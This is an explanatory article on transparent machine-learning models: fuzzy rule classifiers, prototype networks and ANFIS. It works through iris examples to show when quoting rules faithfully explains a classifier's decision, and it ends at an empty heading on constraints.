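# Fuzzy rule classifiers and prototype networks as transparent alternatives to black-box deep learning

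## Transparent models and what makes an explanation faithful

Fuzzy rule classifiers and prototype networks are machine-learning models designed to let a person follow how they get from input to decision. A fuzzy rule classifier applies rules such as "if the petal is long and wide, the flower is virginica", where a petal can be long to a degree. A prototype network compares an input with stored examples and favours the class whose examples are most similar to it. Researchers offer both as alternatives to deep neural networks, which do very well on images and text but whose workings nobody can follow in this way.

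### Classifiers, features and black boxes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "clay-coloured sparrow". It works from features, which are numbers describing the input. For a flower, these might be the length and width of a petal in centimetres, which have a clear meaning before any learning starts. The raw features of a photograph are instead the colour values of its pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values, and no single value is much help in identifying a bird's species.

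A deep neural network computes better features from the raw ones. It passes the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives the right label for most of the training examples. The backbone is the part of the network that turns an image or text into numerical features, and the latent space is the space of those features. Two images are close together in latent space when the backbone gives them similar numbers. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a bird classifier whose backbone turns each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, which result from training the network to reduce its errors.

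A deep network is a black box in the sense that a person cannot understand how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters. An engineer can print out every weight and check every multiplication, and still not know why the network answered "sparrow". Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term more widely to include models that a company keeps secret. Her main example, COMPAS, is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of re-arrest. Unlike a deep network, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it.

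### Explaining afterwards, or reading the model

One response is to leave the black box as it is and explain its decisions from outside. A separate method produces this kind of explanation, called post-hoc, after training, and the explanation plays no part in the model's own computation. For example, a saliency map is an overlay that marks the areas of an image that most influenced the output. LIME, another popular method, alters an input many times, records how the black box's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation.

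The other response is to build a model whose computation a person can read in the first place. Rudin gives an example that fits in four lines. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced it from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
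- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

To explain a prediction one points to the line that produced it. No second model is involved.

### Faithful, plausible, sufficient

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed. For a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, the list above stops at its first line, so "he is male and aged 18 to 20" is a faithful explanation of the prediction.

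An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misstate how the model reached them. Rudin imagines a risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model that does use race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions and yield the false explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

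An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it reports what the model computed. "He has five prior offences" is a very plausible reason for the prediction about the 19-year-old, but it is unfaithful because the computation ended before it reached his record. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They consider this dangerous, because a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning may be in the worst position of all. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, because people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, and would not need the explanation if they understood the model that well.

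A sufficient explanation is a set of stated facts about an input such that every input sharing them gets the same prediction. "More than three prior offences" is sufficient for the list above, because anyone with such a record gets "arrest", by the first line or the third. "Male" is not: a man of 40 with a clean record gets "no arrest". (Some researchers use "sufficiency" for a looser measure, the degree to which a model's output holds up when it receives only the highest-ranked features.)

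The 19-year-old's record is thus plausible and sufficient but unfaithful. Each property can also occur alone, as examples from the bird classifier show. A report that the 112th number at one grid position added 0.4 to the sparrow score is faithful if the arithmetic is right. It is not plausible, because it would convince no birdwatcher, and it is not sufficient, because other photographs with the same number there may get other labels. If a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces the sentence "it has a striped back", that explanation is plausible. But nothing ties it to the classifier's computation, and many birds have striped backs. A printout of all 150,528 pixel values is trivially sufficient, since any input that shares every value is the same photograph, but it doesn't describe any step of the computation and would persuade no one.

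A faithful explanation describes the model accurately, even if the model is wrong about the world. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which indicates the type of equipment, not disease. A faithful explanation of its output would have to mention that word. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) extend the point to models that predict well. They argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not establish how the phenomenon works, because a model can predict outcomes by a different process from the one that produces them.

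### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 essay, Rudin argues from five premises that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

Rudin's most important argument is that a readable model need not be less accurate. She reports that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. The CORELS list matches COMPAS on the Florida data, using three rules where COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. She also offers a theoretical reason, the Rashomon set argument, which she presents as a conjecture. A finite dataset usually allows many different models to come close to the best accuracy, and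 if that set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. She has less evidence for images, mainly early prototype networks that were nearly as accurate as the black boxes from which her collaborators derived them.

Her second premise is that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An explanation model must therefore disagree with the black box on some inputs, though its explanation of a particular decision may still be correct. A user who knows that the two agree 90 percent of the time cannot tell which cases are in the other 10 percent. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly observe that an approximation loses information, and they infer that researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees, for a given model, task or region of inputs.

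The third premise is that even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network did with them.

The remaining premises concern people who must act on a score. A judge may know things that the model does not take into account, such as the seriousness of the current crime, which COMPAS leaves out. If the score is opaque, the judge cannot see the omission and has no principled way to adjust for it. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, independently, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error. Both points are strong arguments against long questionnaires in a courtroom, but they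 have less to do with image classifiers, because pixels are not entered by hand.

Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

The main reply is that an explanation can be false in its details and still give understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that particles do not interact, yet it explains real gases very well under ordinary conditions. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) add that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgements, but people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in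 which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency masks than with the black box alone, and more likely to overrule it when it was wrong. They concede that other studies found no benefit, or found that explanations made people defer more to the machine.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the principle behind this reply, that an explanation is not faulty merely because it is false. But a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result, and she finds that leading post-hoc methods often fail by that standard. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights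 have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The radiology result is therefore good evidence that saliency masks can be useful, but it does not answer Rudin's charge of unfaithfulness.

Rudin holds that interpretable models provide their own explanations, and that these are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg object that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Their precedent is attention weights, the numbers a language network uses to scale the influence of each word. Many researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) observes more broadly that many supposedly interpretable designs turned out not to give faithful explanations. The concern is minor for a list of three rules,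 but greater when the readable part of a model sits on top of a neural network backbone.

### Two families with one structure

A fuzzy rule classifier uses if-then rules whose conditions contain words such as "long" or "narrow". Each word has a curve that assigns every measurement a membership degree between 0 and 1, so a petal might be "long" to degree 0.7. Several rules can apply at once, each to the degree that its conditions hold. In the classic form, the inputs are ordinary measurements, and there is no backbone (a neural network that extracts features).

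A prototype network classifies an input by comparing it with prototypes, which are stored reference points often taken from training examples. For images and text, it usually makes the comparison in latent space, using features extracted by a backbone network. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet, a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the evidence for each species. They stress that the network uses these comparisons to classify, so the explanation is not constructed afterward.

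The two kinds of model have the same skeleton. Each compares the input with stored reference points, turns every comparison into a degree, weighs the degrees, and chooses the class with the most support. In the simplest case the support for class *k* is a weighted sum:

$$S_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j(x)$$

Here $s_j(x)$ is the degree to which input $x$ matches reference point $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that match for or against class $k$. For a fuzzy rule, the reference point is the typical case that its conditions describe. Some fuzzy classifiers use only the strongest rule instead of the sum. If a flower matches the rule for virginica to degree 0.8 and the rule for versicolor to degree 0.3, with equal weights, the model classifies it as virginica, and the two degrees explain why.

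This explanation is faithful as a record of the computation, because those degrees and weights did produce the answer. But readers will normally infer more from it, and a few of those further inferences can be false.

An explanation can mislead when its reference point, such as a prototype or a word, does not mean what it seems to mean. A prototype is a list of numbers, illustrated by a crop from a training photograph. A crop of a sparrow's head does not show whether the numbers encode the beak, the colour of the crown or a twig behind it. The words in a fuzzy rule can also mislead, if training shifts the curve that defines "long" to lengths that no botanist would call long. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of work on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2024, identifies the quality and quantity of prototypes as the main concern.

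The meaning of the degree is just as open to doubt, because "similar" in a prototype network means close in latent space, which can differ from what people see as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021), adding noise too faint to notice made ProtoPNets match the prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach with a high score, while the predicted species stayed correct.

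A display can leave out factors that affect the classification. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that traces of image compression, barely visible to a person, greatly changed the similarity scores, but the explanation did not show them. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, ProtoPNet computes 2,000 similarity scores for every photograph. A display of the top few can report each score correctly and still not be sufficient, because another photograph might match the same prototypes equally well and get a different label.

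## How a fuzzy rule classifier reaches a decision

A small fuzzy rule classifier computes its answer with arithmetic that a person can do by hand, so a worked example can show when quoting a rule explains the answer.

The input here is an iris with petals 4.8 cm long and 1.6 cm wide. The classifier must choose between two species, versicolor and virginica, and it has three rules:

- Rule 1: if the petal is medium in length and medium in width, the flower is versicolor.
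- Rule 2: if the petal is long and wide, the flower is virginica.
- Rule 3: if the petal is long and medium in width, the flower is virginica.

### From measurements to membership degrees

The curve that turns a measurement into a membership degree is a membership function. It defines a fuzzy set, to which a value can belong partly. Lotfi Zadeh proposed such sets in the mid-1960s, as Fernandez, Herrera and colleagues recount in *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The simplest membership function is a triangle with centre $c$ and half-width $h$:

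$$\mu(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|x - c|}{h}\right)$$

The degree is 1 at the centre and falls in a straight line to 0 at a distance $h$ on either side. For petal length, let "medium" be centred at 4.3 cm and "long" at 5.5 cm, both with $h$ = 1.2 cm. A length of 4.8 cm is 0.5 cm from the centre of "medium" and 0.7 cm from the centre of "long", so it is medium to degree 1 − 0.5/1.2 = 0.583 and long to degree 1 − 0.7/1.2 = 0.417. For petal width, let "medium" be centred at 1.3 cm and "wide" at 2.0 cm, both with $h$ = 0.7 cm. A width of 1.6 cm is then medium to degree 0.571 and wide to degree 0.429.

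Each pair of degrees adds up to 1 because the centres of neighbouring triangles lie one half-width apart. Designers often arrange their sets this way, but the triangles don't have to be symmetrical. *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations* (Fernández, Gámez and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier of beer styles in which experts defined the words. The experts' triangle for "amber" starts at 5.25 on a standard colour scale, peaks at 13.25 and ends at 24.

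The other common shape is the Gaussian, or bell curve:

$$\mu(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the width of the bell. With $\sigma$ = 0.51 cm and the same centres, the petal is medium in length to degree 0.62 and long to degree 0.39, so the choice of shape makes little difference to this flower. But a Gaussian never reaches zero, so every rule applies to every input at least slightly, and listing "the rules that applied" requires a cut-off.

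A membership degree measures how well a word fits a known value, here the petal's length. It is not a probability, so a degree of 0.583 does not mean that 58.3 percent of such petals are medium. The degree depends on who defined the word. In Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026), *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, membership in "medium" peaks at the middle value of the dataset the classifier describes, so a text of "medium" positivity is typical of that collection. Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, warn that fuzzy systems can become harder to explain when their words are not grounded in meaning.

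### From conditions to firing strength

The firing strength of a rule is the degree to which all its conditions hold together. Classifiers usually compute this "and" in one of two ways, by multiplying the degrees or by taking the smallest:

$$s_j(x) = \prod_i \mu_{ji}(x_i) \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_j(x) = \min_i \mu_{ji}(x_i)$$

Here $\mu_{ji}$ is the membership function that rule $j$ uses for input $i$. For the iris, the two methods give these values:

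| Rule | Class | Length degree | Width degree | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: medium, medium | versicolor | 0.583 | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.571 |
| 2: long, wide | virginica | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.179 | 0.417 |
| 3: long, medium | virginica | 0.417 | 0.571 | 0.238 | 0.417 |

The minimum depends only on the worst-fitting condition. Rule 1 has a strength of 0.571 because of the width, and a perfectly medium petal length would not raise it. With the product, every condition counts, so long rules fire weakly. Ten conditions that each hold to degree 0.8 give a strength of 0.8 by the minimum and 0.107 by the product. The rest of this example uses products.

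### From firing strengths to a class

All three rules fire, but they don't all predict the same class. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to choose the class of the rule that matches best. Under this single-winner scheme, the classifier labels the iris versicolor because rule 1 fires most strongly, at 0.333.

The alternative is additive voting, in which the classifier sums the strengths of the rules for each class. With the same measurements, words and rules as before, versicolor still has 0.333, but virginica has 0.179 + 0.238 = 0.417, so the answer changes to virginica.

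Suppose a program explains each decision by printing the rule with the highest firing strength. For the single-winner classifier, this explanation is complete, because rule 1 determined the answer and the strengths of rules 2 and 3 made no difference as long as they stayed below 0.333. For the additive classifier, the same printout is obviously wrong, because it gives a versicolor rule as the reason for the answer "virginica". Printing rule 3, the strongest rule for the winning class, would look much more plausible but still be wrong, because rule 3 has less support than rule 1, and virginica won only because rule 2 added to its support.

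Fernández, Gámez and colleagues draw the same distinction for fuzzy decision trees, where each path from the root to a leaf amounts to one or more rules. They note that quoting the path with the highest activation works best with trees that choose the class by maximum matching. Their own beer classifier aggregates votes from all the leaves that fire, so they use a method that can quote several rules. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues likewise say that additive voting makes a decision harder to interpret when it depends on more than one rule.

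The single-winner scheme is easier to explain, and the winning rule explains each decision faithfully, but the decision depends partly on how somebody happened to divide up the rules. Rules 2 and 3 differ only in the word for width, and for any width between 1.3 and 2.0 cm the degrees of "medium" and "wide" add up to 1, so the strengths of the two rules add up to the degree of "long", 0.417. An editor might shorten the list by replacing both with "if the petal is long, the flower is virginica", which seems to mean the same thing. Under additive voting the answer stays virginica. Under the single-winner scheme it changes from versicolor to virginica, because the merged rule fires at 0.417 and beats rule 1.

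Additive voting is more sensitive than the single-winner scheme to gaps in the rule list. No rule covers wide petals of medium length, a combination that fits this flower to degree 0.583 × 0.429 = 0.25. If the designer added a rule assigning such petals to versicolor, that class would win with a total of 0.583. In the single-winner scheme, a new rule firing at 0.25 would not change the decision.

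Many classifiers also give each rule a weight and multiply the firing strength by it. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compute a "dominance score" for each rule from how strongly it fires on training examples of its own class, in absolute terms and relative to the other rules. One of their rule lists sorts comments by stroke patients about their rehabilitation exercises, and its scores range from 0.02 to 0.42. The lowest-scoring rule has to fire 21 times as strongly as the highest-scoring one to beat it. The wording of the rules doesn't show this difference, so an explanation has to include the weights. In the iris example, giving rule 1 a weight of 0.6 and the other rules a weight of 1 would make rule 3 the single winner.

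### Conclusions in words and conclusions as formulas

So far each rule has ended in the name of a species. Fuzzy rules were originally used mainly to control machines, where the output is a quantity such as a valve setting. Two forms of conclusion come from that work. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019) describes both and credits Zadeh with the idea of fuzzy if-then rules. In the Mamdani form, from the 1970s, the conclusion is a fuzzy set. In the Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) form, from 1985, it is a precise value or a formula.

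To compare them on the same flower, suppose that the output is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the flower resembles virginica, with 0.5 as the dividing line. In a Mamdani system, rule 1 might conclude that the resemblance is "low" and rules 2 and 3 that it is "high". Let "low" have degree 1 at a score of 0 and fall in a straight line to degree 0 at a score of 1, and let "high" do the reverse. A common version of the computation then goes as follows:

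1. Cut off the curve for each conclusion at the firing strength of its rule. This leaves "low" up to a height of 0.333, and "high" up to 0.179 for rule 2 and 0.238 for rule 3.
2. Lay the three cut curves over one another and keep the highest value at every point. The curve from rule 2 disappears beneath the one from rule 3.
3. Find the horizontal balance point of the resulting shape. This step, defuzzification, gives 0.47.

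A TSK system takes an average of the conclusions $f_j$, weighted by firing strength:

$$y(x) = \frac{\sum_j s_j(x)\, f_j(x)}{\sum_j s_j(x)}$$

In the simplest case, each conclusion is a constant, here 0 for rule 1 and 1 for rules 2 and 3. The output is 0.417/0.75 = 0.56, so the TSK system classifies the flower as virginica, while the Mamdani system classifies it as versicolor. The results differ because the TSK average counts both virginica rules, whereas the Mamdani computation keeps only the stronger one wherever they have the same conclusion.

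Dividing by the total strength also removes information about how well the rules matched. If an unusual flower matched rule 3 to degree 0.02 and no other rule, the TSK output would be exactly 1, the same as for a perfect virginica. The user also needs to see the firing strengths to know that no rule fitted the flower well.

The full TSK form uses a formula instead of a constant. For example, rule 3 might become "if the petal is long and medium in width, the score is 0.3 × length + 0.4 × width − 1.5", which gives 0.58 for this flower. A longer petal changes the firing strengths of all three rules as well as this score, so the effect of one extra centimetre of length depends on the other formulas too, not just on the 0.3.

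Mamdani rules are easier to read for this reason. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, describes them in its documentation as more intuitive and recommends them for systems built from expert knowledge, such as medical diagnostics. This advantage doesn't extend to the output, though. After step 2 above, the output is a lopsided shape that rises to 0.333 on the low side and 0.238 on the high side, and neither "low" nor "high" describes it. Turning such a shape back into words is called linguistic approximation. According to *On Quantified Linguistic Approximation* (2013), most methods use basic terms, modifiers and connectives (as in "very low" or "low or medium"), which work for simple shapes but may fit more complicated ones less well. The paper suggests adding quantifiers.

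The two forms differ much less when used for classification. If every rule ends in a class name, there is no output shape to describe in words, and a TSK system with constants of 0 and 1 amounts to additive voting followed by a division. The number and length of the rules, and how they are combined, then matter more to a reader than which family the system belongs to.

### Whether the rules explain the output

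Mendel and Bonissone (2021) argue in *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* that if-then rules are not a valid explanation of the output of a Mamdani or TSK fuzzy system. They propose selecting a small subset of the rules and presenting their conditions as symptomatic of the output, which asserts an association and drops the "then". For the additive iris classifier, such an explanation might be "a long petal of medium to large width is symptomatic of virginica".

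The worked example gives their objection some support. No rule has 0.56 or 0.47 as its conclusion, so no rule can be the reason for either number the way one line of the CORELS list was the reason for a prediction of arrest. A fuzzy rule also doesn't guarantee its conclusion, although its if-then form suggests a deduction. In logic, if a rule is true and its condition holds, its conclusion follows regardless of any other rules. Under additive voting, rule 1 fires more strongly than any other rule, but its conclusion still loses.

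*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It holds that the fuzzy sets and rules are self-explanatory, that only the function that calculates the output needs interpretation, and that the faithfulness of this interpretation is not in doubt after a normalisation step. This is fair as a description of the parts, since anyone can check what "long" means and what rule 3 contains. But in the iris example, the output function is what separates versicolor from virginica. Fernandez, Herrera and colleagues connect a fuzzy system's comprehensibility with its rules and definitions, and its intelligibility, meaning whether a person can grasp how it works, with its inference. A system can therefore be comprehensible in this sense while its users misunderstand the inference.

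The objection is strong against systems that blend their rules but weak against single-winner classifiers, whose output is the conclusion of one rule. Even a blending system can be explained faithfully in terms of its rules, by listing every rule that fired, with its strength, and stating that the model added them up. This takes two lines for three rules, but hardly anyone would read a list of sixty, so the difficulty is then choosing a subset that doesn't misrepresent the decision.

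The method that Fernández, Gámez and colleagues use for beer selects one or more rules to quote by comparing the summed activation of the rules for the predicted class with that of the rules for all other classes. On the iris, a selection that kept adding virginica rules until their total exceeded versicolor's 0.333 would start with rule 3 (0.238) and then add rule 2. The explanation would correctly cite both rules.

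Their program then merges the quoted rules into one sentence, grouping the words by attribute. The iris version would be "virginica because it has a long length and a medium/wide width". This covers the same flowers as the two separate rules, because both rules use the word "long". But suppose the quoted rules for a beer were "straw-coloured and low in bitterness" and "amber and high in bitterness". The merged sentence, "straw/amber colour and low/high bitterness", would also describe an amber beer of low bitterness, which neither rule covers.

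*Local explanations of information aggregation with fuzzy linguistic rules* divides the output among the inputs without quoting any rules. The method averages the rate at which the output changes with each input along the straight line from a starting point to the actual input. Multiplying each average by the change in that input gives contributions that add up exactly to the change in output.

If the additive iris classifier's output is defined as virginica's support minus versicolor's, it is −1 for a perfectly medium petal (4.3 by 1.3 cm) and 0.083 for the actual flower. Starting from the medium petal, the flower's extra length contributes 0.744 of the 1.083 rise and its extra width contributes 0.339. These contributions faithfully reflect the whole rule list and show how much each measurement mattered, which quoting rules cannot do. They also depend on the starting point, so an explanation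 that reports them without it is incomplete.

Some researchers pass the rules to a language model to get more natural text. *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* describes one such system, validated in medicine, that aims to balance naturalness with faithfulness. Unlike a text generator used alone, the fuzzy system provides a record of the computation, so a person can check the text against it. This check is still necessary because fluent wording makes an explanation more plausible whether or not it matches the record.

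### Factual and counterfactual explanations

All the explanations so far are factual, meaning that they cite what in the input led to the answer. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different answer, as in "had the petal been narrower, the flower would have been versicolor". Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi (2022), in *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, cite social science findings that people often give contrastive explanations like this. They write that a user can check from such explanations whether the model responds sensibly to changes, and that someone the model has turned down, perhaps for a loan, can learn what to do about it.

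Additive voting classifies the iris as virginica, and we can calculate exactly which changes to the petal would make the answer versicolor. At a length of 4.8 cm, virginica's support stays at 0.417 for any width between 1.3 and 2.0 cm, while versicolor's support is 0.583 times the degree to which the width is medium. Versicolor takes the lead when that degree exceeds 0.714, which happens just below 1.5 cm, so a petal slightly more than a millimetre narrower would have been classified as versicolor. A smaller change in length has the same effect, since any length a little below 4.74 cm gives versicolor at the original width.

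The single-winner scheme classifies the flower as versicolor. The result would have been virginica if the petal had been longer than 4.9 cm or wider than about 1.71 cm.

Under additive voting, none of the changes is large enough to change the word that best describes the measurement. "Medium" best describes a width of both 1.6 cm and 1.5 cm. A counterfactual that used only the words in the rules would have to describe a bigger change than is needed to change the classifier's decision, so a precise counterfactual has to give numbers.

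An exact calculation is easy with two inputs and three rules, but harder with many. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that searches among the rules instead. It has five steps:

1. Train a Mamdani classifier, using only inputs that appear to be causally related to the class.
2. Take the rule with the highest firing strength as the factual rule, and collect all rules that lead to a different class.
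3. Measure how similar each of those rules is to the factual rule, and keep the most similar one. For each input, the similarity is the area under the lower of the two membership curves divided by the area under the higher, and the method adds these ratios up.
4. For each input, find the value at which the membership function in the chosen rule peaks, and subtract the actual value.
5. Put the factual rule, the differences and the new conclusion into a sentence.

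In the iris example, the factual rule is rule 1. Identical triangles have a similarity of 1 and neighbouring ones 1/7. Rule 3 uses the same word for width as rule 1, so it scores 1 + 1/7 = 1.14, while rule 2 scores 2/7 = 0.29. The method picks rule 3, whose sets peak at 5.5 cm and 1.3 cm. Its explanation is that the flower would be virginica if the petal were 0.7 cm longer and 0.3 cm narrower.

That statement is true, but the single-winner classifier would have switched to virginica if the length had increased by just over 0.1 cm, with no change in width. The method moves the input to the peak of every set, which puts it in the middle of the new rule's region when it only had to cross the boundary. Zhang and colleagues say they want the smallest possible change. Choosing the most similar rule serves that aim, but the fourth step works against it.

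The method also assumes a single-winner classifier. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several rules usually fire, but they take only the strongest as the factual rule to keep the explanation concise. The method would start from rule 1 if it were applied unchanged to the additive iris classifier, even though rule 1 supports the losing class.

The paper's demonstration uses 100 irises, half setosa and half versicolor, with each measurement rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One setosa has a petal length of 0.0976 and a petal width of 0.0588, and the chosen versicolor rule has its peaks at 0.8683 and 0.7212. The required increases are therefore 0.7707 and 0.6624. The sentence printed in the paper instead gives 0.0151 and 0.0029, which would leave the petal far below those peaks. The sentence also includes a recommendation to shorten the sepal (the leaf-like part outside the petals) by 0.0791,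 although the sepal's length is "low" both before and after the change.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Stepin and colleagues that does not select inputs for causal relevance. Both methods produced the desired class for all 100 flowers. This is hardly a test, at least of Zhang's method, because a rule fires at full strength when every input is at the peak of its set, and no other rule can fire more strongly. The causal method used three inputs instead of four, and its changes were smaller on average (0.644 against 0.739, measured by the sum of squared differences). The results come from one small, easy dataset, and Zhang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

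The causal method left out sepal width because it kept only the estimated Markov blanket of the class, the set of variables that, once known, makes the others uninformative about it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a counterfactual which includes a merely correlated input misleads people, because intervening on that input would not alter the outcome. This is a good reason for caution when someone intends to act on the advice. But a classifier's answer depends on whatever inputs its rules mention, causal or not. If a rule uses sepal width, changing the recorded sepal width can change the answer, and anyone checking the classifier needs to know that. Conversely, stretching a setosa's petals might change the classifier's answer but would not turn the flower into a versicolor.

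Practical advice must also be limited to things people can change. Zhang and colleagues note that their method treats every input as adjustable by any amount, so if a classifier used an adult's height, the resulting advice could be to become taller.

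## How neuro-fuzzy networks learn their rules

In the iris example, a person chose the rules, the curves that define the words, and the conclusions. A neuro-fuzzy network does the same computation but learns some or all of its numbers from training data. The best-known design is ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which J.-S. R. Jang introduced in 1993.

### The five layers of ANFIS

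ANFIS is a TSK system laid out as a neural network. For the petal of 4.8 by 1.6 cm and the same three rules, with a conclusion of 0 for versicolor and 1 for virginica, its layers work as follows:

1. The first layer computes the four membership degrees.
2. The second multiplies the degrees in each rule, which gives firing strengths of 0.333, 0.179 and 0.238.
3. The third divides each strength by their total, 0.75. The normalised strengths are 0.444, 0.238 and 0.317.
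4. The fourth multiplies each normalised strength by the rule's conclusion, which gives 0, 0.238 and 0.317.
5. The fifth adds these up to 0.556.

This is the TSK output described earlier. The layout lets a program work backwards from an error in the output and calculate how a small change in any curve or conclusion would affect that error.

### How training sets the numbers

ANFIS learns its conclusions and its curves by different methods. As long as the curves stay fixed, the output is a plain weighted sum of the conclusions, so least squares can find the best conclusions in a single calculation. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, use this version:

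$$\hat{c} = (\Phi^\top \Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top y$$

Here $\Phi$ is a table of normalised strengths with one row per training example and one column per rule, $y$ lists the correct outputs, and $\hat{c}$ lists the conclusions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large conclusions.

The curves have no such one-step solution, because their centres and widths affect the output through exponentials and a division. ANFIS adjusts them by gradient descent, which shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a Gaussian set with centre $c$ and width $\sigma$, the firing strength $s$ of a rule changes at these rates:

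$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial c} = s\,\frac{x-c}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial \sigma} = s\,\frac{(x-c)^2}{\sigma^3}$$

Training alternates between the two methods over many passes through the data.

Suppose the petal above came from a virginica, so the correct output is 1. If the centre of "long" moves from 5.5 to 5.4 cm, the petal becomes long to degree 0.5 and the output rises from 0.556 to 0.600. Gradient descent therefore lowers the centre. If the data contain enough virginicas with petals of this length, "long" will keep moving towards "medium", whose centre is at 4.3 cm.

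### What training does to the words

Training error does not depend on whether anyone would call 5.4 cm "long". Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, write that the curves ANFIS learns often lose their linguistic meaning and become overlapping or irregular.

*Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) includes a model with heavily overlapping fuzzy sets. The model predicts how fast water passes through a desalination membrane. It learned its fuzzy sets by clustering, which groups similar examples and makes a rule from each group. On a rescaled measure of pressure difference, two rules have Gaussian sets with centres at 0.1 and 0.2, both with width 0.6. A value halfway between the centres belongs to both sets with a degree above 0.99, so no pair of words could describe the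 difference between them. The model has 18 rules, but only four are different at the one decimal place printed in the paper.

Sets can also leave gaps. In some of the networks Khaled and colleagues trained for their work on alternating optimisation, neighbouring centres bunched together and left parts of the range almost uncovered. An input in a gap matches every rule poorly, but the division in the third layer still gives it an ordinary-looking output.

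A person can follow the arithmetic just as easily after training has shifted the fuzzy sets. But "the petal is long" is then a faithful explanation only if the reader takes "long" to mean the learned curve rather than its usual sense.

Some of the damage occurs before training starts, because developers often begin with wide sets, which overlap from the outset. They do this because narrow Gaussian sets can make training unstable, owing to the $\sigma^3$ in the formula above. Khaled and colleagues trained a 30-rule ANFIS on power plant data with different starting widths, measured as fractions of the input range. With a width of 0.25, the model explained 94 percent of the variation in the plant's output (an R² of 0.94). With a width of 0.0625, R² was −3.9, far worse than always predicting the average. When they replaced the Gaussian with the Cauchy function, $1/(1+((x-c)/\gamma)^2)$, which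 falls away more slowly, R² stayed near 0.94 for all six starting widths.

### Constraints on sets and rules

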